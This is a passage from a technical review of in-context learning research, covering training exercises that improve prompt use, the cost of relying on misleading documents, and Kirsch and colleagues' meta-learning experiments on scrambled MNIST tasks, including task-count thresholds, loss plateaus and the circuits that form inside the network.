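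Checking that the document was necessary contributed a modest part of the improvement. In a comparison with 3,000 examples each, the model scored 19.2% with the check and 17.8% without it. The comparison did not isolate the effect of rewriting. The choice of teacher also mattered, as three teachers given the same questions produced students scoring between 19.7% and 22.8%. Students could improve without reasoning for longer. The best student's reasoning grew to more than twice its original length, but the student of another teacher, GLM-5.2, gained six points while reasoning no longer than the original model.

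The gains carried over to other kinds of material. By the team's rough classification, accuracy on CL-bench tasks rose from 17.5% to 31.1% with fictional texts, but only from 9.0% to 12.2% with public documents, even though the training documents were all public. Outside CL-bench, the best student improved from 57.7% to 71.7% on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, and from 47.4% to 63.8% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Coding scores hardly changed, and recall of facts declined slightly on some tests. Not all of these gains came from learning to use documents, however. The student of GLM-5.2 improved almost as much on the puzzles but got worse at following instructions, losing nine points on the AdvancedIF test.

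### Practice transfers selectively

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of training exercise in *From Copying to Composition* and found that each improved a different skill. Their main test uses invented word endings. In a prompt where "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak, the form for many big wugs is "wug-or-nak". The prompt demonstrates other combinations but not this one. A model that copies the closest demonstration, "zud-or-um", will answer "wug-or-um". The endings change with every prompt, so, as in symbol tuning, there is no fixed mapping to memorize.

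The first kind of exercise consisted of synthetic documents in the same form as the test, with different words and endings. Yang and colleagues continued pretraining SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, for a billion tokens and replaced 3% of the text with these documents. The model then wrote the correct form 99.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% after the same amount of ordinary text. Real passages that define a term and use it later did not help. The model apparently needed questions whose answers depended on the definitions.

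This skill did not generalize far. A smaller model could apply it to versions of the test that used arbitrary codes or the noun endings of Southern Quechua. But when the researchers trained five models with 7 to 8 billion weights on similar documents, all five scored close to perfect on the original test and did not reliably improve on other tasks that involve combining parts. One lost about 20 points on SCAN, a test of turning simple commands into sequences of actions.

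For the second kind of exercise, a language model turned real passages into short problems that define a label, term or rule and then ask a question about it. Some resemble symbol tuning, with made-up words as labels for passages. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on these exercises and compared it with a copy trained on the original passages. On classification datasets absent from training, with made-up class names, accuracy rose by 17.6 points for question types (TREC), 17.2 for encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) and 3.7 for Yahoo topics. Accuracy with flipped labels also rose, by 3.6 to 13.6 points. The model did as badly as before on the word endings, and it lost a few points on some tests of reasoning about places and family relations.

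Yang and colleagues conclude that a model gets better at using the prompt in the particular way its training repeatedly requires. Their results for made-up and flipped labels, from much smaller models, support those of Wei and colleagues. Such narrow transfer is harder to reconcile with the broad improvement that Wei and colleagues saw on lists and strings. Yang and colleagues found gains of only three to four points on list functions. The two groups used models of different sizes and quite different training exercises, and either difference may matter.

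### A possible cost of relying on the prompt

A model that learns to rely on its prompt may also rely on a misleading one. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights on multiple-choice questions about law, health, economics and psychology. Each question came with eight one-sentence documents. Either none, four or all eight were relevant and supported the correct answer, and the rest came from another subject. The researchers then tested the models with helpful documents, with no documents, and with documents that pointed to a wrong answer.

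| Model and relevant documents in training | Helpful documents | No documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, none of 8 | 47.7 | 28.6 | 25.6 |
| 0.6B, all 8 | 73.8 | 23.2 | 8.9 |
| 14B, none of 8 | 86.3 | 64.7 | 43.0 |
| 14B, all 8 | 89.8 | 58.4 | 28.5 |

Training with relevant documents improved accuracy when the test documents were helpful and reduced it otherwise. The largest model gained 3.5 points with helpful documents but lost 6.3 without any and 14.5 with misleading ones. The intermediate sizes showed the same pattern, though the loss without documents was small and uncertain at 8B. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the pattern to training, which does less to make the model store knowledge in its weights when the prompt supplies the answer.

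They did not test symbol tuning. The documents in their training stated facts that the model could also have learned, whereas an arbitrary symbol has its meaning only within one prompt, so there is nothing useful to store. Following the prompt against prior knowledge is also correct when labels are flipped, because demonstrations can define what a label means within a prompt, but it is a mistake when a misleading document makes, for example, a false medical claim.

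The closest evidence for symbol tuning itself comes from Wei and colleagues, who tested their models without demonstrations on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge. Scores fell by at most 1.7 points after symbol tuning, which is within the variation they saw between training checkpoints. This is mildly reassuring about missing context, but the test did not cover misleading context.

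## General-purpose in-context learning: from memorizing tasks to learning new ones

MetaICL and symbol tuning start with a pretrained model, but Kirsch and colleagues started with random weights. They asked when a transformer learns a procedure general enough to work on datasets unlike any in its training.

### Making many tasks from one dataset

Such training needs far more tasks than the 142 datasets that Min and colleagues collected for MetaICL. Kirsch and colleagues therefore generated tasks from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. To make task $k$, a program draws a random matrix $A^{(k)}$ and a random reordering $\rho^{(k)}$ of the ten labels. It applies them to every image $\bar{x}$ and label $\bar{y}$:

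$$x = A^{(k)}\bar{x}, \qquad y = \rho^{(k)}(\bar{y}), \qquad A^{(k)}_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1/N_x)$$

Here $N_x$ is the number of pixel values, and the last expression means that each matrix entry is a random number with mean 0 and variance $1/N_x$. The matrix turns every pixel into a weighted sum of all the pixels, which makes the picture unrecognizable. But this variance preserves the squared distance between two images on average, so similar images tend to stay similar.

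Suppose that an image of a seven had only two pixels. Two tasks might change it like this:

```
original:  (1.0, 0.5)   label 7
task 1:    (0.4, 0.6)   label 2
task 2:    (0.1, 1.0)   label 9
```

Every image of a seven has the label 2 in task 1 and 9 in task 2. In a new task, the model can find the right label only by comparing the image with earlier labeled images.

Training follows four steps:

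1. Draw $K$ matrices and $K$ label orders, and keep them for the whole run.
2. For each sequence, pick one of the $K$ tasks and 100 images from it.
3. At position $i$, give the transformer the image $x_i$ and the previous label $y_{i-1}$, and let it predict $y_i$.
4. Add up the cross-entropy loss over all positions and adjust the weights to reduce it.

Because of the offset in step 3, the model receives each label only after predicting it. The test images come from a part of the dataset not used in training.

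### Three phases

Kirsch and colleagues trained separate models with different values of $K$. For each one, they compared accuracy on the first image, before the model had seen any labels, with accuracy on the last, after 99 demonstrations. The comparison revealed three kinds of behavior:

| Behavior | Seen task, first to last image | Unseen task, first to last image |
|---|---|---|
| Task memorization | high from the start | stays low |
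| Task identification | rises | stays low |
| General learning-to-learn | rises | rises |

With few training tasks, the model memorizes all of them, apparently recognizing each from a single scrambled image. With more tasks, it needs the demonstrations to identify the task. With even more, it can also learn tasks with a new matrix and label order, including tasks made from Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

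An ordinary classifier that receives one image at a time never makes this last transition. When Kirsch and colleagues trained such classifiers on the same tasks, the number of tasks a classifier could fit grew in proportion to its size, as if each weight stored a fixed amount of information. A large enough transformer could fit a seemingly unlimited number, presumably because a general learning procedure needs no more capacity as tasks are added.

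The transition required at least $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ tasks, and it was abrupt. In runs with a smaller model and about 6,000 tasks, some random starting points led to memorization and others to generalization, with almost no runs in between.

### What sets the threshold

The figure of 8,192 is specific to this set-up. In another of Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, models trained on 16,384 tasks still memorized them.

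*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) found two thresholds in the number of tasks used to train small transformers. Each task was a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorized them. Models trained on more than an estimated 7,000 generalized and should continue to do so however long training lasts. Between the two thresholds, models generalized at first but memorized the chains after further training. The upper threshold is close to 8,192, but the tasks are so different that this is probably a coincidence.

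The lower threshold depends on whether the network learns to generalize before it memorizes the chains. The circuit that generalizes takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorizing takes longer with more chains. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the generalizing circuit's learning, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the network each chain's identity, the threshold rose tenfold. The upper threshold seems to reflect limited capacity. In a simplified model, removing one layer from the part that recalls each chain's probabilities lowered the upper threshold by a factor of ten.

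Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, observed the same return to memorization in three other settings, including linear regression. The training time before this return grew faster than the number of tasks. They explain this as a trade-off in which memorizing gives a lower training loss but is a more complex solution, so models adopt it only after enough training. A threshold measured after a fixed number of steps, as in Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, might therefore shift if training continued.

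Capacity may not matter everywhere. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained models on three common tasks and a varying number of rare ones that together made up 10% of the data. Adding rare tasks pushed the models towards generalization, but only when each rare task got less data as a result. Making the network 16 times wider only delayed the change. In this set-up, the cause was having little data per task. Kirsch and colleagues' results cannot separate the effect of capacity from that of data per task, because adding tasks to a training run of fixed length also leaves less data for each.

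The variety of the tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) represents linear tasks as directions on a sphere and trains models on those within a given angle of one pole. The models handled tasks near the opposite pole only when the training region extended about 120 degrees from the first pole, past the equator. The number of dimensions did not change this angle, but in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), inputs with more dimensions required more tasks for comparable performance.

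### Transfer to unfamiliar datasets

Kirsch and colleagues next tested whether a procedure learned on scrambled MNIST works on other images. The table gives percent accuracy after 99 demonstrations; guessing would score about 10%. KMNIST contains cursive Japanese characters, CIFAR10 small photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN photographed house numbers.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | KMNIST | CIFAR10 | SVHN |
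|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (SGD) | 70.3 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 14.8 | 10.2 |
| MAML | 53.7 | 48.4 | 36.3 | 17.4 | 11.3 |
| LSTM | 25.4 | 28.1 | 18.1 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| VSML | 79.0 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 24.1 | 17.5 |
| Transformer | 73.7 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 19.4 | 14.6 |

The transformer beat gradient descent on all five datasets. VSML did better still, but its design already contains part of the solution. It consists of many small recurrent networks with shared weights, so the order of the input values makes no difference, whereas the transformer had to learn this from its training tasks. The LSTM, a standard recurrent network, barely learned.

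The comparison with gradient descent somewhat favors the transformer, because the SGD classifier updated its weights only once per example. A more thoroughly fitted classifier can be hard to beat. *RepICL* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several recent in-context learners with logistic regression, a simple classifier fitted afresh to the 25 labeled examples of each task. The inputs were features, lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes from a text, image or sound. Logistic regression beat every existing in-context learner in all 12 test settings. The comparison did not include Kirsch and colleagues' model.

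### Adding prior knowledge

An accuracy of 19.4% on CIFAR10 is of little practical use. The random matrices prevent the model from learning anything specific to images, for example that neighboring pixels often belong to the same object. This makes the procedure general, but it also means the model has to learn about photographs from 99 scrambled examples.

Kirsch and colleagues restored some of this knowledge without changing the learning method. They passed each image through a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and scrambled the resulting features instead of the pixels. The pretrained network's weights stayed frozen. A transformer meta-trained only on MNIST features reached about 45% on CIFAR10 with the same number of examples. It still worked on a wide range of other datasets, although the features helped most with images like those in ImageNet.

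The learning procedure can thus remain general while the knowledge comes from elsewhere. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2025) also used frozen ImageNet features, but replaced the artificial tasks with 30 small image datasets from ten domains. When tested on a domain absent from meta-training, its models could match, and sometimes beat, models trained on one large dataset.

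But different pretrained networks produce very different features. Liu and colleagues' model, RepICL, handles this by centering and rescaling the features within each task before making predictions. It beat logistic regression in all 12 settings, including tests on a kind of data absent from meta-training, such as audio after training on text and images. The same rescaling did not improve existing learners, so the benefit came from meta-training with it. RepICL therefore has more built into it than Kirsch and colleagues' transformer.

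### Memory matters more than the number of weights

The LSTM's poor result raises the question of what an architecture needs for this kind of learning. An in-context learner cannot store what it learns from the demonstrations in its weights, so it must hold all of it in its state. State size is how much information from earlier in the sequence the network can use for its next prediction.

An LSTM compresses the whole past into one list of numbers, of length 256 in this comparison. A transformer keeps separate numbers for every position and layer, so its state size grows roughly as

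$$N_S \propto N_K \times N_L \times N_T$$

where $N_K$ is the size of the vectors that attention compares, $N_L$ the number of layers and $N_T$ the sequence length. With Kirsch and colleagues' default values, this is $32 \times 4 \times 100 = 12{,}800$ for each of eight attention heads, the units that look up earlier positions in parallel.

Across several architectures tested at different state sizes, models with similar state sizes learned about equally well, even though their numbers of weights differed markedly. In VSML, for example, adding more copies of its small network enlarges the state but adds few weights. The evidence for state size is a correlation across architectures, and ease of training also affected the results. LSTMs with more than 256 state values were harder to optimize, so a lack of memory may not be the only reason the LSTM in the table did poorly.

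### The loss plateau

Even a transformer with enough memory and tasks may appear to learn nothing for a long time. In one run with 65,536 tasks, the training loss barely fell for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During the plateau, the model memorized small accidental patterns in the training tasks, which slightly increased its loss on new tasks.

The shuffled labels help explain the delay. A model that cannot identify the task and ignores the demonstrations can achieve a loss no lower than $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats, the ten-label counterpart of the $\ln 2$ limit in symbol tuning. To improve on this, it must learn both to compare images and to look up the corresponding labels. Kirsch and colleagues found that, during the plateau, the gradients were very small in all but the last layer, so most of the network was hardly changing.

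Larger batches, which average the gradient over more sequences, reduced the noise and shortened the plateau, but the model processed more sequences in total before the loss fell. More training tasks made the plateau longer. After 50,000 steps, models with too few tasks had memorized them, and models with too many for their batch size were still on the plateau. Only models in between had learned to generalize. Adjusting the optimizer to amplify small gradients more strongly shortened the plateau by more than half.

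The most effective remedy was to repeat one label order in a fraction of each batch, which eliminated the plateau. The model still learned the general procedure even when this order dominated the training data. Kirsch and colleagues describe the repeated order as an easier problem that prepares the model for the harder one, but they could not explain how the transition happens.

*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) offers a possible mechanism, based on a linear regression task. Repeating a pattern across training sequences speeds up learning of the weights for that pattern. The model then attends more to the relevant positions, which helps it learn everything else. The plateau also became shorter on data without the repetition. This mechanism may also explain the effect of repeated labels, but that is still a conjecture.

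These results suggest that a model starting from random weights benefits from some regularity as well as from changing labels. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that natural language has such regularity, with some parts that are easy to memorize and others that require learning from context.

### What changes inside the network

A sudden drop in the loss suggests that a new mechanism has formed. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tracked such changes in a small transformer trained on three tasks. Each task used a different random assignment of labels to the same 64 classes. A prompt contained four demonstrations and a query. The query's class did not have to appear in the demonstrations, so the model generally could not answer just by copying a label.

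Accuracy rose in three jumps. At first the model ignored the demonstrations and scored 30–40%, about what it would get by guessing which of the three tasks applied. It then began to use the labels in the prompt, but not the items they belonged to, and reached about 75%. Finally, the first layer began joining each item to its label, the second layer used these pairs, and accuracy reached 100%.

It may seem odd that labels help without their items. Minegishi and colleagues explain it with a simpler case of two tasks, in which each of $K$ classes has its own label and no class appears twice in a prompt. The model knows the query's label in each task, so it has two candidates. If one of them is already in the prompt, it belongs to a different class and must be wrong. In the current task, the wrong candidate is the label of one of the $K-1$ other classes, four of which are in the prompt. It therefore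 appears with probability $4/(K-1)$, and otherwise the model has to guess:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{4}{K-1} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{4}{K-1}\right) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

The formula gives an accuracy of 79% for 8 classes and 56% for 32, and the measured accuracies matched it almost exactly. The accuracy of such a model should not depend on which item has which label, and accuracy with shuffled labels did rise when this mechanism formed. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that similar circuits explain why random labels did so little harm in Min and colleagues' experiments. They did not test this directly in a large model, but in GPT2-XL, a pretrained language model, they found attention patterns resembling the final circuit, with early layers connecting labels to their texts and later layers attending to the labels.

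These stages appeared in sequence during training on a fixed set of tasks, whereas Kirsch and colleagues' phases appeared as the number of tasks grew. The final circuit still only had to identify one of three known tasks. Gibson and colleagues' work on Markov chains shows how learning a new task differs from identifying a known one. Their generalizing circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next, which works for any chain. Their memorizing circuit summarizes the whole sequence to identify the chain, then recalls that chain's probabilities from the weights. When the researchers transplanted this summary from one sequence into another, the model made predictions for the wrong chain.

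The same network can both recognize tasks from training and learn new ones. Yan and colleagues trained a model on sequences of rolls from biased dice, then removed the part of its activations that represented the common training tasks. This eliminated the benefit of context on those tasks but reduced it by only 12% on new ones. Removing another, nearly perpendicular part reduced the benefit by 4% on the common tasks and 96% on new ones.

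### A new source for every sequence

If more tasks favor general learning, one option is never to repeat a task. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) did this with the Prior-Fitted Language Model, a transformer with 300 million weights trained on 150 billion bytes of synthetic data and no real text.

A new random program generates each training sequence. The program has 8 to 32 nodes. Each node holds a number and updates it using the values of a few other nodes, a random formula and some noise. At every step, eight of the nodes supply one bit each to form a byte. Some nodes change only every second, fourth or even sixty-fourth step, which creates patterns over longer distances. Since no program repeats, the model can predict a sequence only by working out its patterns from the bytes so far.

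The researchers then froze the model's weights and gave it Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. They measured the average cross-entropy loss in base 2, which is the average number of bits needed to encode the next byte. Assigning equal probability to all 256 possible bytes would give a loss of 8 bits. After a million bytes of context, the loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. The languages can't be ranked by difficulty from these figures, because a character takes about one byte in English, two in Arabic and three in the other four.

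The same model could learn from other kinds of data. Over about half a million bytes, it averaged 1.54 bits per byte on source code, compared with 1.82 for PPMd, a strong general-purpose compression program. Its advantage on DNA was small, at 1.94 bits per byte compared with 2.09 for PPMd and 1.99 for a simple model of neighboring bytes. When picking the larger of two three-digit numbers after 8,192 examples, it was right 97% of the time if one was half the other, but only 68% if they differed by a fifteenth. It made no progress on the binary digits of π, whose rule is not apparent from the digits.

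Real text did influence the design, however, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose their generator's settings based on how well the resulting models transferred to natural language. The results measure only how well the model predicts the next byte, so they do not show that it understands what it reads. Even after a million bytes, about 200,000 English words, its predictions were still worse than those of modern language models trained on trillions of tokens.
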